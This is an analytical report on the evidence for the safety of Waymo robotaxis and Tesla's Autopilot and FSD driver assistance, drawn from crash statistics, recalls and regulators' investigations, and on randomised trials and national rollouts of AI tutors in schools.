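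Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. Its total is just short of the 275 million miles that even a fleet with no deaths would need, by Kalra and Paddock's calculation. As indirect evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

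The 271.3 million miles also mix many versions of the software, an objection Bryan Reimer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology makes in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Waymo answers that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent miles dominate the total. The fleet drove about a third of the total in the first half of 2026. Pooling the versions is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but it cannot reveal a fault that one update introduced and that caused no crashes.

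A good average also doesn't show how safe the cars will be in a particular city. Jang used 648 crashes in four metropolitan areas to estimate how much weight an insurer should give a city's own robotaxi record when setting a price there. The weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, meaning that the city's own record would make up 12% to 46% of the estimate and experience elsewhere would make up the rest.

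### The insurers' study and the missing mileage

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. It used crash reports that robotaxi companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. Many of these described events that no ordinary driver would report, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park.

The researchers first removed hundreds of duplicate records, then cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had happened. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They decided that a person would report a crash if an airbag had gone off, but not if someone complained of pain and left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 89 involving Waymo vehicles, 64 of them in driverless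 operation.

Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period. IIHS found they had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, which implies about 200 expected crashes against the 64 observed. A count of 64 typically varies by about eight by chance, so chance does not explain the gap. Misjudged reports could explain it only if the researchers had wrongly excluded more than 130 driverless Waymo crashes. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

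| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 (Waymo) | Injury crashes compared with human drivers (Waymo) | Police-reportable crashes compared with human drivers, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | −87% | Not included |
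| All areas | 271.3 million | −82% | −68% |

The Austin figure of 4% more crashes is weak evidence of danger, because Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024 and the sample was small. The San Francisco results are harder to explain, because the city has the largest reduction of the three biggest areas in Waymo's figures but the smallest reduction in the IIHS study. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards dense districts probably raises the human crash rate it uses for comparison there. The evidence for an overall reduction is much stronger than the evidence for the exact reduction in any one city.

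The IIHS analysis is independent but relies on mileage data from Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only one that discloses its mileage voluntarily. The study found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former rival, and 10 involving Amazon's Zoox, but without mileage data IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for either company. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the current system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

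A crash count without mileage can make a fleet look more or less safe than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes in California that year, but this may only mean that Waymo does most of the driving. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that in Los Angeles, Waymo's crashes tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles was falling. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) notes that Tesla, which also runs driverless taxis, says on its website that they have caused no injuries. Without a mileage figure, that statement is weak evidence of safety, because a fleet with Waymo's injury-crash rate would have about a 70% chance of no injury crashes in its first half a million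 miles.

Researchers can partly work around the gap. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that automated and human drivers have. This requires no mileage data, but it cannot show who crashes more often. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying problem, which is that the company running a system usually holds the best data for judging it and also has an interest in the result. They recommend open methods and independent replication.

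### Faults that caused few crashes

Cameras on Austin's school buses film vehicles that pass illegally. In autumn 2025 they began to record Waymo cars driving past buses that had stopped for children, with red lights flashing and a stop arm extended. In one case, according to a school district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car passed just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

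According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault came from a software update dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November. Waymo then recalled 3,067 vehicles. A robotaxi recall is usually an official record of a software change and doesn't require a trip to a garage.

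The correction didn't end the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district had counted 19 violations by late November, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. The cars in some of those five cases may not yet have received the update. But by January the count was 23, and Education Week (2026) reports that violations had continued after the December recall. Districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to keep its cars away while children travel to and from school.

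One later case was caused by human error. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. Six vehicles passed the bus, including some with human drivers, and no one was hurt. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

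None of the violations that Waymo traced to the update caused a collision, so the fault did not affect its crash rates. Waymo's criteria include traffic rules, and stopping for a school bus is a basic one. Someone could have staged the situation on a closed track before the release, which suggests a gap in testing rather than an unmeasurable risk.

Waymo's cars also had a fault in how they handled flooded roads. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40-mile-an-hour speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept it off the road. The same day Waymo barred its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, and it later recalled 3,791 vehicles. Waymo responded quickly to a single event in which nobody was hurt,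 but the response may not have gone far enough, because in May the company paused service in Texas and Georgia over cars entering flooded streets. By October Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

Crash statistics do not show when a robotaxi delays an ambulance. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, large numbers of robotaxis stopped and requested help at once, and there were too few remote workers to respond. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and one held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company.

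### Freeway construction zones

On 11 April 2026, about five months after freeway passenger service began, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo paused freeway rides the next day.

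In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says this happened because some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and some gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that police chased the car as it sped up through the zone, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

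In June Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. New software made the cars better at recognising construction zones and slowed them down when they might be in one. Every affected car had the update by 29 June. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Sataua reports that passenger rides resumed gradually from late July.

Waymo recorded eight more cases of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall filings. On 5 November three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). That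 day Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive, but three more drove into a construction zone on 9 November.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The DMV said the problem had come back after an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the faults. The company suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

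The 95% figure is compatible with the ban because Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. The IIHS data end in 2024, before Waymo carried the public on freeways. Waymo tested for years before that launch, but no published crash comparison showed that its cars were safer than human drivers on freeways. Freeways were a new operating domain, with higher speeds and workers on foot where drivers do not expect them.

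Waymo's main reply is that the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and it reports none from any of the 11 closed-lane cases that autumn. But after only 11 entries without a collision, the chance of one on each entry could still be as high as about one in four, with 95% confidence. The true risk may be far lower, but a regulator who waited for the crash rate to settle the question would be acting only after a car had hit a construction worker.

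The company also says that such events are largely isolated and that most rides are uneventful. It was responding to a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic, Scripps News reports. At half a million rides a week, a few hundred incidents could be a small share. But repeated cases of the same fault after a repair suggest that the repair did not work, even if most rides are uneventful. Waymo also cites RAND's "The Enemy of Good", which argues that releasing self-driving cars before they are perfect saves more lives than waiting. This is a good reason to keep robotaxis on city streets, where the evidence favours them, but it does not show that they were ready for freeways.

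In May, Waymo's own safety committee stopped freeway rides within a day of the Bay Area incidents, before any reported injury, which is how post-release monitoring should work. Waymo's decision to return to freeways in the summer looks premature in hindsight. In the November pause, Waymo again acted before the state did, but its first restriction failed within three days.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The recall over closed freeway lanes had no permanent repair yet, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways. The second recall followed a collision on 8 May, when a car stopped at a police officer's signal, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and drove on, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. Waymo completed the software update for that recall on 6 November, six months after the crash. It is still testing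 on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its service on city streets continues to grow. In early December it opened rides to unaccompanied teenagers in six more cities, including San Antonio.

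## Driver assistance in private cars: testing by customers

Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves, but only in places and conditions the company has approved. Millions of private cars have software that steers, brakes and accelerates while the owner sits at the wheel and watches for mistakes. Tesla sells the best-known examples, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Federal investigators found that many drivers who crashed while using Autopilot were not paying enough attention. Tesla's figures suggest that drivers using FSD crash less often than other Tesla drivers, but the advantage is much smaller than the company advertises.

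### The driver as part of the safety system

Engineers sort driving automation into levels. A robotaxi is Level 4: it does all the driving in the places and conditions it was designed for, and can reach a safe stop without a person's help. Autopilot and FSD are Level 2, so the driver must watch the road at all times and take over when necessary, and remains responsible for obeying traffic law.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission seeking European approval for FSD, points out that the level defines who is responsible, not how good the software is. Tesla argues that FSD can be safe without driving flawlessly, because an attentive driver will correct its mistakes and the car monitors the driver's attention.

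Better software may not make a car safer if the driver pays less attention as a result. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver catches 999 out of 1,000. The car then crashes once in a million miles. If an update makes mistakes ten times rarer, but the driver relaxes and catches only 99 out of 100, the car still crashes once in a million miles.

People are bad at this kind of watching. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer jump around a dial and report the rare jumps that were twice the usual length. The volunteers missed more of these long jumps after the first half hour.

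### Unfinished software on public roads

Tesla has developed FSD since 2020. For years the company called it "Beta", the software industry's word for a version that still needs testing. InsideEVs' *Check Out Tesla's FSD Beta Crash Stats* reported that about 400,000 people were using the Beta on public roads. Tesla now calls it FSD (Supervised) and sends new versions to its cars over the internet. By February 2026, customers had driven more than 8.2 billion miles with it, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

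No test fleet could gather that much experience before release, and Tesla can repair some faults quickly. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation of a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the cars had hit garage doors and parked vehicles at low speed, that nobody was hurt, and that Tesla had sent out fixes. A customer who finds a fault at highway speed may be killed. Updates can also make supervision harder, because a driver who has learned where one version goes wrong may not know where the next one will.

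### The Autopilot investigation and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators excluded 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on, or the evidence was unclear.

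In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. For 109 crashes, investigators estimated how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The time was at least five seconds in 59 of them, and more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 480 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on braking, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

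The drivers who crashed had satisfied Tesla's monitoring checks, which shows that the monitoring was inadequate. These numbers can't be used to estimate how often Autopilot drivers stop paying attention, because they leave out drivers who see a stopped truck and brake in time.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with software that would operate in a wide range of conditions. When a driver adjusted the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off, whereas other manufacturers' systems allowed the adjustment and then resumed by themselves. In 55 crashes, drivers appear to have switched Autosteer off without realising, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the system too much. The agency considered the misuse foreseeable, and rivals already had safer designs, so Tesla could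 have found much of this risk before release.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). Teslarati reports that the remedy was a software update that added checks on the driver and suspended drivers from Autosteer for repeated inattention. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the update worked. It had already found 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so the drivers who most needed the protection could go without some of it. The second investigation still appears to be open as of December 2026.

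### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

An attentive driver can prevent a crash only if there is time to react. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating traffic violations by cars using FSD, in an inquiry covering 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction against a red light. Some cars had first stopped completely, and a driver waiting at a red light has little reason to expect the car to set off. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since addressed the problem. Other cars moved into oncoming lanes with little warning.

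By December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 company crash reports and 4 media reports about Tesla's FSD. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with FSD on and with it off. Nobody can turn the reports into a rate without those figures.

An older investigation, from October 2024, concerns how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust. FSD relies on cameras and is supposed to detect when their view is poor and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the warning came immediately before impact or not at all, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Tesla updated the software after the fatal crash, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

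In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) upgraded this case to an engineering analysis, which often comes before a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) notes that the drivers may not have known they needed to intervene. The agency also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". In 2021 Tesla had stopped using radar, which works better than cameras in fog and glare.

| Subject of the investigation | Vehicles | What NHTSA had found | Status in December 2026 |
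|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | 2,031,220 | 20 crashes after the update | Apparently open since April 2024 |
| FSD in poor visibility | 3,203,754 | 9 crashes, 1 death | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| FSD traffic violations | 2,882,566 | 58 incidents, 23 injuries at opening | Apparently still a preliminary evaluation |
| Unexpected braking | 695,000 | Low demonstrated hazard | Closed July 2026 |
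| Moving a parked car by phone | About 2.59 million | Minor damage, no injuries | Closed April 2026 |

The vehicle numbers overlap and count cars that have the feature, even if their owners seldom use it. NHTSA's reason for closing the braking case comes from Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

A crash report that lists FSD as engaged doesn't prove that FSD caused the crash. In July 2026 federal investigators confirmed that a driver had overridden the system in one fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). But outsiders often cannot check the cause of a crash. In November *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three further cases in federal records that lacked much of the detail. NHTSA (2025)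 is also auditing Tesla for submitting crash reports late. Tesla blames the delays on a data collection fault that it says it has fixed.

### Tesla's published safety figures

In November 2025, Tesla reported 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles of FSD driving in North America, or one every 5.1 million miles. It estimated that all American drivers had one every 699,000 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla bases its claim of "7x fewer" major collisions, a reduction of about 86%, on this comparison.

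Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. It counts the collision against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before the crash, which sensibly includes cases where the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Koopman raises several objections to the comparison. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that new cars have. Tesla's count excludes crashes in which a car needed towing but no airbag went off, while the national figure includes them. Federal rules require companies to report crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was active, but Tesla's limit is five seconds. The worst crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them.

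Tesla's own data support the objection about old cars. In figures from February 2026, manually driven Teslas without modern safety features had a major collision every 855,000 miles, not much better than the national average. Newer Teslas, also driven manually, had one every 2.2 million miles.

Tesla answers that the most direct comparison is with its own manually driven cars, because the same sensors record both, and that the comparison with the national average only reinforces it. Manually driven Teslas are a much better comparator than the national average. The January to October 2025 data in *Article 39* imply that FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features.

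Part of that gap comes from where people use FSD. Highways, which have fewer crashes per mile, made up 63% of FSD driving but only 46% of manual driving. *Article 39* improves on Tesla's earlier method by separating four kinds of road:

| Road | FSD miles | Major collisions with FSD | Expected at the manual rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 1,206 million | 142 | 257 | −45% |
| Main roads | 201 million | 29 | 92 | −69% |
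| Urban collectors | 423 million | 162 | 321 | −50% |
| Local streets | 82 million | 49 | 82 | −40% |
| All | 1,912 million | 382 | 752 | −49% |

The collision counts are calculated from Tesla's daily averages. The expected count is the manual collision rate on each kind of road multiplied by the miles driven there with FSD. After this correction for road type, collisions with FSD are about half the expected number. Chance cannot explain the gap between 382 actual and 752 expected collisions, but differences between the miles driven with FSD and those driven manually might. Tesla says it cannot adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and that its results do not prove cause and effect. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain, the hardest miles count as manual driving. A crash ten seconds after the driver takes over would also count as manual.

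The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, took part in a months-long audit of the collision data, which makes simple counting errors less likely. Tesla also cites 793,000 miles of European testing, supervised by trained drivers, without a collision caused by FSD. By the rule of three, that shows only with 95% confidence that such collisions happen less than once every 264,000 miles under those conditions.

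More recent data are less favourable. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, counted 950 crashes with airbag deployment in federal reports on Tesla's driver assistance for the first nine months of 2026. That was about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier, and Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than mileage. The share of FSD miles driven off highways also rose, from 36% to 42%. At 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%.

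### Insurers' research on partial automation

Tesla's comparison doesn't show how much automated steering adds to simpler safety features. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined this in older Nissans and BMWs. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, but Nissan's partial automation brought no further reduction, according to Hagerty's *Research Offers Little Evidence That Partial Automation Prevents Crashes*. In BMWs and Minis, the reduction was 13% with emergency braking and 25% in cars that also had adaptive cruise control. BMW's partial automation brought no statistically significant further reduction, eDriving reports.

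Claims don't record whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was using, as CleanTechnica (2024) notes. Many small collisions in car parks could therefore hide a benefit on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, instead used police reports to compare rear-end and lane-departure crashes per mile on limited-access roads, where drivers mostly use partial automation. She also looked at slow roads, because if cars with the system crash less there too, the likely reason is a difference in the cars or their owners.

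The study still found no convincing additional benefit. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats" in IIHS (2024). The cars dated from 2013 to 2019 and their systems did far less than FSD does now, so the result doesn't refute Tesla's figures, but it gives a reason to doubt that supervised automation reduces crashes merely because it takes over some of the work.

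### Whether drivers are watching

Tesla says that FSD drivers remain attentive. In *Article 39* it reports that 2.5% of 513 million lane changes by FSD came within seven seconds after a driver-monitoring warning. That is about 13 million lane changes, and the figure counts only inattention that the monitoring system detected. The Autopilot investigation showed that drivers could satisfy an earlier version of Tesla's checks without watching the road properly.

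Tesla also tracked where drivers looked before 28,307 lane changes in its European test cars. Before moving right, 92% of those using FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 81% of those driving manually. But these were test drivers, and a glance at the car's screen counted as a check. Tesla says rides with untrained drivers gave consistent results. Attention is also more likely to fade on a long, uneventful stretch than during a lane change. For highways, Tesla reports a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD as without it, though a driver who isn't tired can still be distracted by a phone.

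Tesla is asking European regulators to let FSD begin manoeuvres such as lane changes while it is warning the driver to pay attention. Tesla argues that such moments are rare and that FSD changes lanes safely. If regulators agree, safety at those moments will depend mainly on the software, even though FSD is a Level 2 system, which requires an attentive driver.

On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, past cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. If it was, the monitoring system failed to wake him or stop the car in time.

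## Schools: AI tutors rolled out nationally and tested in classrooms

An AI tutor is a chatbot set up to help pupils with schoolwork. It can leave a pupil without something they should have learned, a harm that nobody would report as an incident. Homework looks better while the pupil has the tool, so the gap appears only when it is gone, often in an exam. Schools therefore have no equivalent of a count of car crashes. To find this harm, researchers have to test pupils without the AI and compare them with similar pupils who never had it. They have now done this several times, with results that range from a clear loss to gains as large as those from human tutors. Estonia and El Salvador started national programmes before most of those results existed.

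### The experiment in Turkey

The best-known trial took place at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which was published in a journal in 2025. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher went over a topic at the board, then pupils practised on set problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

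Only the practice period differed between the three groups:

- The control group had textbooks and notes.
- The GPT Base group had laptops with a chat program much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's model GPT-4.
- The GPT Tutor group had the same program with guardrails. Its hidden instructions contained the correct solutions and pupils' common mistakes, supplied by teachers, and required the model to give hints rather than answers.

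An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores, here out of 100:

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than the control group. The 95% interval for that loss runs from about 1 to 10 points, so it is much clearer that they did worse than how much worse they did. The GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same as the control group, so the guardrails prevented most or all of the loss but produced no measurable gain on the exam.

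A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought both programs had succeeded. Pupils with GPT Base did not realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Even high achievers were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. Homework marks and pupil surveys are the easiest evidence for a school to collect, but neither would have revealed the harm here.

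The researchers concluded that pupils with GPT Base did worse on the exam mainly because they had copied answers during practice. Most of them asked GPT-4 for the answer and so skipped the thinking the exercise was meant to prompt. GPT-4's mistakes were another possible cause, since it was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. But its logical errors, the more common kind, made no clear difference to how much pupils lost on the matching exam problems.

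The trial used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. Copying teaches students no more when the answers are more reliable, so the loss could well persist with a newer model, but this trial cannot show whether it does. It also covered only one subject in one school, and students took the exam directly after the practice. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that he had not expected the AI to harm learning, and that the long-term effects needed much more research.

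### Later trials with other designs

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the British mathematics platform Eedi, describes a trial with far closer supervision. It ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When pupils answered a question wrongly, 91 of them received a written hint and the other 74 chatted online with a tutor. Each chat was randomly assigned to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message and could rewrite it before the pupil saw it.

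The main test of lasting learning was the first question on the next topic. Pupils answered it correctly 66.2% of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 60.7% after one with a human tutor and 56.2% after a written hint. LearnLM's advantage over human tutors may be due to chance, since the 95% interval includes zero (−1.4 to +12.4 percentage points). The evidence for its advantage over hints is much stronger.

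The tutors sent 74% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They stepped in most often because the questioning had gone on too long and the pupil was losing patience. When they later reviewed the messages they had changed, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. That count excludes any mistake a tutor overlooked and approved. Even if none of the 3,617 drafts was harmful, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the harmful rate is below about 1 in 1,200, assuming the messages were independent. At that rate, a national service sending a million messages a day could send about 800 harmful ones daily. The trial also can't show how pupils would do without the human tutors, or after months with the AI, because the same pupils moved between LearnLM and people from one chat to the next.

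The World Bank tested a general chatbot in public secondary schools in Edo State, Nigeria, in mid-2024. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week after-school English programme in which teachers guided pupils' use of Microsoft Copilot, also based on GPT-4. Pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. But the test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which pupils would pick up simply by using a chatbot for six weeks. The study also measured the effect of the whole programme, including the teachers and extra hours, so the chatbot's share of the gain is unknown.

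An ordinary chatbot can help people learn without a special programme. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and most of the AI users worked with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. All the students then took tests without AI. Those who had access to AI while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on the same day and 3.9 points higher a week later.

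The students were older than the Turkish pupils, and most who used the AI asked it to explain things. About 9% of users, probably only about seven students, had it do the writing for them. Their essays were much better than the control group's, but they had lost that advantage when they wrote alone a week later. The comparison is weak evidence by itself because the group was so small and its members had chosen to work that way. Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments, including the Turkish one, in which researchers steered some learners towards working with the AI rather than copying from it. Later test scores rose in four of the six.

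Most of the American students used nearly all of their 35 minutes whether or not they had AI. At home, a pupil who gets the answer quickly can stop. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed usage logs from the mathematics platform ALEKS and concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and what they learned from them. Four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS, and logs are weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study of Chinese secondary pupils that fits this explanation, because the loss in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest.

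Newer models can do much more of the teaching. In *StudentBench* (2026), a two-month trial in summer 2026, AI tutors planned lessons and wrote exercises for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate study, with little guidance from people. Learning gains were equivalent to those from human tutors. However, the study counted differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent, so a loss as large as the one in Turkey, about 0.2, could also have counted as equivalent.

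The largest trial covered 7,200 students at 19 universities over three semesters. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students did better in supervised, in-person exams when their own instructors had designed the AI tools for the course. This is good evidence that AI can improve learning, but the students were adults using many different tools, so a ministry can't infer that one app will work in every school.

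Trial results also go out of date, as a car's safety record does when its software changes. By the time the Eedi results appeared, Google had moved LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) therefore argues for rapid randomised trials while products are still changing. It tested an AI tutor called Medly against ordinary revision for school science exams in England.

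### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's president, Alar Karis, announced the AI Leap programme in February 2025, and teacher training began that August. The education ministry, Estonian companies and private donors back the programme. Its head, Ivo Visak, acknowledges in an interview with the public broadcaster ERR (*AI Leap project lead*) that many head teachers had already settled their plans for the year when it was announced. During the 2025–26 school year, pupils in grades 10 and 11 gained access to ITI, a learning app that responds to many questions with further questions. The programme is now expanding to vocational schools, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026).

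ITI works on much the same principle as GPT Tutor, but Estonian pupils can switch to any chatbot they like. Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* reports that some prefer one that gives the answer immediately. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and another member of staff made sure that nobody opened other websites.

After the first year, Visak wrote that about 12,500 pupils had opened an ITI account, but only 4,000 to 5,700 used the app each month in spring 2026. Pupils rated it 3.07 out of 5 on average, and complained most often that it asked too many questions. The rating is weak evidence of whether ITI works, given how badly the Turkish pupils judged their own learning. Low usage is a bigger problem, because guardrails don't help pupils who do their homework with another chatbot.

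A research group led by Jaan Aru at the University of Tartu is studying the effects of AI Leap's app, ITI, and expects to finish by the end of 2026, several months into the programme's second year. If the study compares pupils who chose to use ITI with those who did not, it will be hard to tell how much the app helped, because pupils who choose an app that makes them think might have done well anyway.

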